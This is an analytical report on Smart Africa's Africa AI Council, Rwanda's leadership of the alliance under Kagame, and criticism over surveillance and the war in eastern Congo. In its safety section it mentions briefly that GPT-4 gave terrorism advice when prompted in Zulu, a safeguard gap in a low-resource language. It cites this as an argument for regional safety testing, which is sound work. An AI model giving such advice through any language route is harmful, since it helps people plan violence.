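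In February 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP launched an initiative, separate from the Kigali fund, to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 (eTrade for all, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). By October they were moving it into delivery (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*, 2026). In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund for African AI (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026). He would have had less reason to do so if the Kigali fund were working.

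### The Board establishes the Council

The Transform Africa Summit opened in Conakry on 12 November 2025 with AI as its theme. Ben Mohamed (2025), in *Transform Africa Summit 2025*, identifies Kagame and Guinea's president, Mamadi Doumbouya, as the summit's patrons. Kagame also chaired the Board's twelfth meeting there, which was only its second since November 2021.

The Board formally established the Council, according to a Smart Africa announcement carried by allAfrica on 18 November. Kagame presided over the decision, but no published account describes the discussion or how he used his position as chair, so any personal influence on the outcome is inferred. His quoted remarks were about carrying out plans. "Every delay takes away Africa's credibility," he told the meeting, according to RADIOTV10's *President Kagame calls for action and collaboration to drive Africa's digital transformation*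 (2025).

At the summit, Kagame argued that success depends on which problems Africans apply AI to, as well as on how fast they deploy it. He expected AI to add 5% to Rwanda's GDP, mainly through fields such as healthcare, education and farming. The government's upper figure was 6%.

The Council's job is to make recommendations on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Its published mandate gives it no power to bind governments or spend money. Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the ITU ran the selection, which drew over 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities. Seven of the 15 seats went to the ICT ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe.

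The eight independent members are:

- Paulin Basinga, Africa director of the Gates Foundation
- Karim Beguir, head of the AI company InstaDeep
- Yasser Shaker, head of Orange's business in the Middle East and Africa
- Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub
- Akua Gyekye, head of government affairs for Africa at Microsoft
- Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria
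- Walid Naffati, editor-in-chief of the Tunisian outlet Tunisie Haut Débit
- Alex Okosi, head of Google in sub-Saharan Africa

Ingabire is Rwanda's minister on the Council. Basinga is also Rwandan but sits as an independent member. Formally, having one of the seven ministers gives Rwanda no more weight than Chad or Togo. South Africa, which led the work on the AI Blueprint, has no such seat. The announcement doesn't name a chair for the Council. Kagame isn't a member, and the Steering Committee sits between the Council and the Board he chairs.

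Koné said the Council would help Africa become "a creator, not merely a consumer" of AI. The presence of Google, Microsoft and Orange conflicts somewhat with that aim, since all three sell technology or connections to African customers. But they also run infrastructure that most African AI projects will need for some time, and without them the Council might produce plans that nobody could carry out.

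### The Council's first year

The Council first met in person in early March 2026, alongside the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Afterwards Smart Africa's director for AI, Didier Nkurikiyimfura, spoke of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*). Wolfenden's short report contains no decisions or recommendations, so it is hard to tell what the members agreed.

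On 5 March, Smart Africa and MeetKai, a Los Angeles company, announced a more concrete project, a pilot in five African countries under the Council's oversight. MeetKai is to install its MKA1 system on local infrastructure, adapt it to African languages and help governments automate services in health, farming, education and administration. The governments would control where their data is stored and how they develop and use the models, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai launch sovereign AI infrastructure pilot* (2026). The partners had not yet named the countries.

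Both sides call this sovereign AI. Suppose a health ministry in one of the five countries builds an appointment service on MKA1. Its patients' records could stay in the country, out of reach of a foreign cloud provider, but the ministry would depend on MeetKai, a foreign vendor. If MeetKai raised its prices or stopped updating the system, the ministry would have to pay, find another supplier or maintain the software itself. Training local engineers to run and modify the system would reduce this risk, and the plan includes building technical capabilities.

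### How much of this concerns safety

Most of the Council's work concerns investment, skills and access. One of its six themes is governance, which covers regulation, standards and ethics. No theme is devoted to safety or to severe risks, such as the use of AI in biological attacks or a loss of human control over AI systems.

Wiaterek and colleagues predicted this in May 2025, expecting the Council to put innovation first and avoid positions heavy on regulation. They proposed that it convene a temporary group of safety and security experts to develop a common African position and speak for the Council abroad. A permanent regional task force would then test whether AI systems used in Africa meet safety standards.

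They argue for a regional body partly because of cost, since few African governments could build this expertise alone, and partly because testing elsewhere can miss some risks. They point out that language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on terrorism when prompted in Zulu. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could easily miss such problems.

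The Council's list of themes, published six months later, includes neither the working group nor the task force. The governance group could still take up the subject. The declaration gives it some basis, since the signatories promised safeguards against harm and wanted the scientific panel to study AI's risks. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a speaker presented the Council as a response to cultural bias, which might arise when outsiders train AI on African languages (IGF, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025). Bias is a real risk but much narrower than those in the proposal by Wiaterek and colleagues.

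Kagame has said little about safety. In Kigali he acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about AI, especially over privacy and safety, and said people have a responsibility to use technology for good. He didn't propose any tests or limits.

### The African Union's strategy and the question of duplication

The African Union adopted its own AI strategy in July 2024, before Smart Africa announced the Africa AI Council. The Union's Executive Council of ministers had endorsed an outline and told the African Union Commission to speed up the drafting. According to the African Union, a working group of member states and pan-African organisations had guided the text. The strategy covers many of the same subjects as the Africa AI Council's six themes but goes further on safety. As *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) points out, it calls for a yearly conference on AI safety and security and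 an expert group on what AI means for peace and security.

No prominent critic appears to have accused the Council of duplicating the African Union's work, though the objection is an obvious one. The African Union has a mandate from all 55 of its members, while Smart Africa has 42 members. A second continental body could divide scarce experts and donor money or give governments conflicting advice.

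Smart Africa's supporters can answer that the African Union helped to create the Council. The Union's Commission co-chairs the Steering Committee, took part in choosing the members and signed the declaration, which commits governments to policies in line with the Union's strategy. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* describes the declaration as combining parts of that strategy, Smart Africa's Blueprint and other frameworks. This is a good answer to any suggestion that the two organisations are rivals, but a weaker one to concerns about overlap, because shared committees don't settle who does what. It would be sensible to leave strategy to the African Union and have the Council advise on carrying it out, but nobody has published a division of roles.

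### The AI for Good Global Commission

On 8 July 2026 Kagame also helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva. He co-chairs it with Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce, and the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair. The ITU set up the commission to find practical ways to strengthen trust in AI, widen access to it and apply it to real problems, according to Davison (2026) in *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission*. The 44 founding members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Africa holds eight seats, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*.

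Kagame argued at the launch that neither governments nor companies could deliver AI's benefits alone. His model was the Broadband Commission, which he had co-chaired for 16 years. He said it had "actually delivered results", because every continent gained more connectivity in that time (allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026)). Connectivity did grow, but that doesn't show that the Broadband Commission caused the growth, since cheaper phones and private investment in mobile networks would have connected many people anyway.

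In a speech the same day, Kagame said that Africa will have the world's largest and fastest-growing workforce by 2050 and that investing in young Africans who already build AI tools would benefit everyone (allAfrica's *Kagame Says Investing in Africa's AI Solutions a Win for Everyone* (2026)). Umunota also reported that he named computing capacity, reliable internet and affordable electricity as the priorities, and warned that rivalry between major powers could turn AI into a weapon of competition. He had made largely the same arguments in Kigali 15 months earlier, and was now addressing them to the companies that sell the chips and cloud services.

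The documented link behind this appointment is between Kagame and the ITU, and it is older than Smart Africa. The ITU's biography of him for the new commission mentions the Broadband Commission, which Benioff also praised him for, but not Smart Africa. Chairing the alliance may have helped indirectly, since Bogdan-Martin sits on its Board and would know him from there too.

### The AI Leaders Collective

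On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa's Secretariat and the Digital Impact Alliance, a non-profit that works on digital policy, launched the AI Leaders Collective in Kigali. The two organisations had already worked together for six years on a network where African officials compare data policies.

The Collective is to help the Council's six working groups, one for each theme. A group picks a single question, and officials, researchers, companies and other practitioners from Africa and abroad work on it in a short "sprint". They share what they have tried and why it worked or failed. For example, the data group might ask how two countries can share health records without breaking either one's privacy law, and a government that has tried this could explain what went wrong so that others can avoid the same mistake.

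The organisers say they don't want to create another standalone forum. Africapreneurs expects the results to be easier to track than broad declarations because each sprint starts from a concrete question, but that depends on the organisers publishing both the questions and the answers. At the launch, they didn't give dates for the first sprints or rules for choosing participants.

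## Praise and criticism of Rwanda's leadership

The first argument for Rwanda as host and chair is its effective government. *Is the world finally growing weary of Kagame's excesses?*, from the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, is mostly hostile to Kagame but grants that many Rwandans may support him for his "relatively efficient government and intolerance of incompetent and corrupt officials". It adds that many foreign governments like to see Rwanda as the "Singapore of Africa", a state effective enough to excuse some loss of democracy. It also asks why such a state still needs foreign aid for some 40% of its budget.

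In *Les vecteurs et moyens de l'influence extérieure grandissante du Rwanda*, Augé (2026) attributes Rwanda's influence abroad to skilled officials and centralised decision-making. About ten people at the top share the same information and can advise Kagame, even to reverse course. Kagame has been president since 2000, which also gives Smart Africa some continuity. Kenya, Mali, Burkina Faso and Gabon, four of its seven founding states, have changed presidents since 2013.

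Rwanda is also good at maintaining relations with governments that are at odds with each other. Morocco and Algeria have had no diplomatic relations since 2021, but Rwanda has an embassy in each, and both joined Smart Africa while Kagame was chair. Rwanda now has 50 embassies, while Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa have cut back. Its economy is about a tenth the size of Morocco's, so larger states may find it a less threatening host than one of their rivals. This last point is an inference, since Augé doesn't discuss Smart Africa.

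### How connected Rwanda is

By mid-2025, 38% of Rwandans were online, according to ITU data that allAfrica reported. This matched the African average for the first time, so Rwanda had been below average for most of the period in which Kagame chaired Smart Africa, an alliance for spreading internet access.

CIPESA, an African digital-rights group, gives a slightly lower estimate of 34.2% for the start of 2025 in its *Universal Periodic Review* submission to the United Nations. CIPESA criticizes the government over censorship, but also says that Rwanda's digital infrastructure has expanded and that access has improved significantly.

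The American organisation Freedom House, which rates political and internet freedom around the world, gave Rwanda 13 points out of 25 for access in 2025. The detailed scores in Freedom House's *Rwanda* show where the trouble lies:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does the state refrain from cutting or restricting connections? | 5 out of 6 |
| Is the infrastructure good enough? | 3 out of 6 |
| Can people afford access, wherever they live? | 1 out of 3 |
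| Are the regulators independent? | 1 out of 4 |

Digital public services are harder to judge from outside. Rwandans increasingly use their national ID number to access services and make transactions electronically, according to a summary of the CIPESA submission published by APC, a network of digital-rights groups. The summary also calls for an effective legal framework for the ID. Rwanda's rise in the AI readiness index supports the favourable case too, though this evidence is partly circular. Overall, Rwanda seems to have been better at building networks and services than at getting people to use them.

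### The European Commission's agreement with Smart Africa

In December 2024 the European Commission signed an administrative arrangement with Smart Africa, a framework for cooperation on networks, online government services and AI. Two of the Commission's directors-general signed it with Koné, according to *Global Gateway*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The two sides also signed two grant agreements. One, funded by the EU and Germany, supports common African rules on data. The other pays for study visits, workshops and a toolkit to help governments put services online.

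Jozef Síkela, the EU commissioner for international partnerships, spoke of "our successful partnership with Smart Africa". On its digital policy website, BMZ Digital, Germany's development ministry calls the alliance one of its most important contacts in the field.

This is good evidence that European officials trust the Secretariat with money and policy work. It is weaker evidence of confidence in Rwanda, because the announcement mentions neither Rwanda nor Kagame. The Commission also signed eight weeks before M23, a rebel group that Rwanda backs, took the Congolese city of Goma, so the signing doesn't show how officials viewed Rwanda after that.

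Cooperation continued after that. According to a 2025 Council of the EU document, which also mentions the Africa AI Council, the EU bases its AI work with Smart Africa on the arrangement. The EU has been less supportive of Rwanda's army. Augé notes that in March 2026 it announced it would not renew its funding for Rwandan troops in Mozambique. European officials seem to treat Smart Africa and Rwanda as separate partners.

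### Civil liberties and surveillance

Freedom House rated Rwanda "Not Free" online in 2025, with 34 points out of 100, down from 36. It took off one point because internet users received long prison sentences. In October 2024, for example, a YouTube user got seven years for genocide denial, inciting division and spreading false information. It took off the other point because new rules require SIM card buyers to pass a biometric check and phone companies to keep the registration data for ten years.

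RURA, the utilities regulator, wrote the SIM rules and is also in charge of Rwanda's ethical guidelines on AI. A Rwandan who suspects that a phone company's AI system is misusing this biometric data could complain to RURA, which ordered the companies to collect it, or go to court. But Freedom House's *Rwanda* (2026), part of its broader survey of political rights, gives the country zero out of four on each of two measures: judicial independence and people's freedom to speak on political subjects without fear of surveillance or retribution.

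Some criticism concerns AI. Before the July 2024 elections, social media accounts spread synthetic or manipulated content that praised the government and attacked its critics. In March 2025, when Rwanda broke off relations with Belgium, Rwandan accounts used similar methods to harass Belgian officials. Freedom House calls the people behind such campaigns pro-government trolls, but that label doesn't prove that the government directs them.

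Freedom House also lists spyware among the tactics the Rwandan state uses against Rwandans abroad, along with threats to their families, abduction and assassination. The main targets are people who challenge the government or question its version of Rwandan history. In 2021 Vincent Biruta, then foreign minister, denied that Rwanda had Pegasus, the best-known spyware of this kind.

Kagame won the 2024 presidential election with 99.18% of the vote, up from 98.79% in 2017. According to the Institute for Security Studies, dubious convictions kept Bernard Ntaganda and Victoire Ingabire Umuhoza off the ballot, and the election commission rejected a third critic, Diane Rwigara, over her paperwork. The two candidates who ran against Kagame got less than 1% between them. The result is a poor measure of his popularity, since voters had no serious alternative.

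Kagame's defenders point to stability and economic growth since the 1994 genocide, and Freedom House acknowledges both. The genocide also gives Rwanda an obvious and fair reason to punish denial of it, but it doesn't justify prison for vaguer offences such as spreading false information, and it is no defence against criticism about spyware.

When a state promotes rules on AI, the main risk is that they will bind companies but not the government. Rwanda can sincerely want medical AI that works well in Kinyarwanda and still use AI to watch its critics. A sensible test of any AI rules Rwanda proposes is whether they cover the police and intelligence services, and whether someone outside the government can enforce them. The ethical guidelines appear to be voluntary, so they would fail this test.

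Replacing Rwanda as chair wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. CIVICUS Monitor, which rates how freely citizens can organise and speak, gives Rwanda 25 out of 100. Among other Smart Africa members, Uganda and Zimbabwe get 28, Mali 26, South Sudan 21 and Eswatini 15.

### The war in eastern Congo

The gravest charge against Kagame's government is that it supports the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo. M23 seized Goma and Bukavu, the largest cities in the east of the country, in early 2025, and United Nations experts have since reported that Rwanda exercises significant control over the group. Their estimate of the number of Rwandan soldiers in the provinces of North and South Kivu rose from 3,000–4,000 in mid-2024 to 14,000–18,000 in late 2025, a figure they called conservative. The Associated Press, which saw the experts' report in July 2026, wrote that they had found no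 sign of a significant withdrawal, although Rwanda had signed a peace agreement the previous December.

The experts have also accused Rwanda's army and M23 of executions and of forcing large numbers of people from their homes, according to AFP's *UN experts accuse Rwandan army of 'summary executions' in DR Congo* (2025). In June 2026 the UN Security Council again demanded, in *Resolution 2825 (2026)*, that Rwandan forces leave Congo unconditionally and stop supporting M23. The Council also told Congo's army to stop supporting the FDLR, a Hutu militia that includes people who took part in the genocide.

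Diarra (2026) reports in *US Sanctions Rwanda's Defence Ministry* that Rwanda denies backing M23. Rwanda says its forces are defending the country against the Congolese army and the FDLR. The experts replied in 2025 that the FDLR was not the main reason for Rwanda's military support, according to a Reuters report in The Citizen.

A commentary in The New Times called this incoherent, because the same experts had written that M23's advance "decimated FDLR ranks". But an army can badly weaken a militia while fighting mainly for territory, so the two findings are compatible. The defenders have stronger evidence that the militia is real and that Congo helps it. The experts confirmed in 2026 that Congo's army was still working with the FDLR, despite promising to stop.

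The United States widened its sanctions several times in 2026:

- On 2 March it sanctioned Rwanda's army.
- In the middle of the year it added the Gasabo Gold Refinery, which it accused of being part of a network working with M23.
- On 28 October it added the defence ministry and Zigama, a savings society that serves the security forces.

The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Rwandan Ministry of Defence and Financial Institution Supporting M23* announced the October sanctions. The Treasury alleged that a Zigama branch had helped move gold from M23's territory to Kigali, according to Newsroom America's *US Sanctions Rwandan Defence Ministry and Bank Over M23 Support* (2026). In a statement that allAfrica carried in French, Human Rights Watch explained that these sanctions freeze the targets' assets in the United States and in practice stop them from using the dollar abroad.

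Washington gave TotalEnergies and ExxonMobil a waiver to work with the Rwandan troops who guard gas projects in Mozambique, according to a press report that Augé cites. Rwanda had threatened to withdraw these troops after the March sanctions.

None of the sanctioned bodies belongs to Smart Africa or runs Rwanda's digital policy, so the sanctions should have little direct effect on the Secretariat. They could still make donors and companies more wary of working in Kigali. The ITU still named Kagame co-chair of its AI commission in July 2026, four months after the United States sanctioned Rwanda's army.

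The war may also explain why Congo didn't sign the declaration at the 2025 Kigali summit. Smart Africa didn't host that summit, so the missing signature isn't evidence of Congo's place in the organization.

The war is awkward for an alliance of heads of state. A Congolese president who attended a Board meeting would have to accept Kagame as chair while Congo is suing Rwanda at the International Court of Justice over the violence. Smart Africa's mediation procedure would not help, because it covers only disagreements about the meaning of the alliance's treaty.

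### Rwanda's image abroad

On 6 April 2025, two days after the Kigali summit ended, the Washington firm Yorktown Solutions filed the summit's web page with the US Department of Justice. Its client was the Rwanda Development Board, the agency that promotes the country to investors and tourists. American law requires people who work for foreign governments to disclose the material they distribute for those governments.

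The filing is a 14-page printout of C4IR Rwanda's page about the summit, including the declaration's aims and a programme with remarks by Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to the page, the summit had more than 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities. The filing shows that Rwanda used the summit to promote itself in the United States, but it does not show who received the material or what the work cost. Koné appears only as a speaker, so the filing is not evidence that Rwanda uses Smart Africa in the same way.

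Augé describes technology as one of several fields, along with sport, tourism and military cooperation, through which Rwanda tries to gain influence and, above all, foreign investment. The Development Board, whose head attends cabinet meetings and reports directly to Kagame, also pays for the "Visit Rwanda" slogan on the shirts of football clubs such as Arsenal and Paris Saint-Germain.

Augé also finds that Rwanda lobbied to place its own people at the top of pan-African institutions. Donald Kaberuka became president of the African Development Bank in 2005, and Claver Gatete has led the UN's Economic Commission for Africa since 2023. Louise Mushikiwabo, who signed Smart Africa's host country agreement as foreign minister, now heads the international organisation of French-speaking countries.

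Smart Africa only partly fits this pattern. Rwanda has the chair but has never held the Director General's post, which would give it more control over the alliance's daily work. Its choice of the more visible role suggests that it cares more about prestige than control, though other members may have objected to one country holding both posts.

The alliance is probably a minor source of that prestige. Augé argues that Rwanda gains far more from its soldiers. Their deployment in northern Mozambique since 2021 has made Rwanda hard to replace for companies from several of the world's largest economies, and has brought Kagame international respectability. Augé deliberately leaves out the war in Congo, where the same army has badly damaged Rwanda's reputation.

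Rwanda's defenders can fairly say that every host of an international body wants attention, and that Smart Africa gains from a well-known chair. Kagame made 48 foreign trips in 2019, 27 of them within Africa, and few leaders could promote the alliance so widely. Self-promotion becomes a problem when it replaces results, as with the summit's $60 billion fund.

### Who benefits at home

Rwanda has led Smart Africa's work on smart cities since 2014. In an opinion piece in The New Times in August 2026, the engineer and entrepreneur Papias Dedeki Kazawadi asked whether such projects improve life for Rwandans. He questioned what is smart about intelligent transport if people can't afford to travel, or inclusive about digital services if they lack electricity, devices or the skills to use them. He warned of "inequality with better software". He attributed most of the failures to weak institutions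 and poor execution, and argued that sensors can't make up for either.

Kazawadi writes about Africa in general and gives no figures for Rwanda, but the national statistics support some of his worries. Only 19% of rural people use the internet, half the national rate. Price and the lack of a suitable device are the main reasons people stay offline, according to APC, and both hold women back more because women have less education and lower incomes. About 8.5 million of Rwanda's 13.8 million people are not online, and most of them would need someone else's help to book a clinic appointment through an app.

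The government's answer is to extend the network, aiming for universal internet access by 2030. Going from 38% to 100% in about five years looks very unlikely while prices remain high for so many households. Its better answer is to design services that don't need the internet. A farmer with a basic handset could use a voice line if the AI Scaling Hub offers its farming advice that way. The hub's results will be a better test of whether AI helps ordinary Rwandans than any international ranking.

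Public opinion is a poor guide here. Freedom House scores Rwanda zero on independent media and on online self-censorship. ICNL, which studies civil society law, reports that the state expects non-profit groups to align with its priorities and often forces them to. If a smart-city project pushed up rents or an AI service gave bad advice, local groups might well keep quiet. Kazawadi's article shows that some criticism is published, though he doesn't blame any official or name any Rwandan project.

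### Criticism of the alliance itself

Most of this criticism is about Kagame's government. Freedom House, Augé and the Institute for Security Studies do not discuss how Smart Africa works, and the UN experts' findings concern an army and a rebel group. These sources give good reasons to doubt Rwanda as a model for AI governance, but they are not evidence that the Secretariat spies on anyone, shares data with Rwandan intelligence or weakens its advice to suit the host.

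Direct criticism is less common and much milder. CIO Africa's Mbego and News Ghana both complain about a declaration that Smart Africa helped to draft, but neither accuses the alliance of abuse. The possible overlap with the African Union's AI strategy and the unexplained length of Kagame's time as chair are more serious for the alliance, because its members could fix both.
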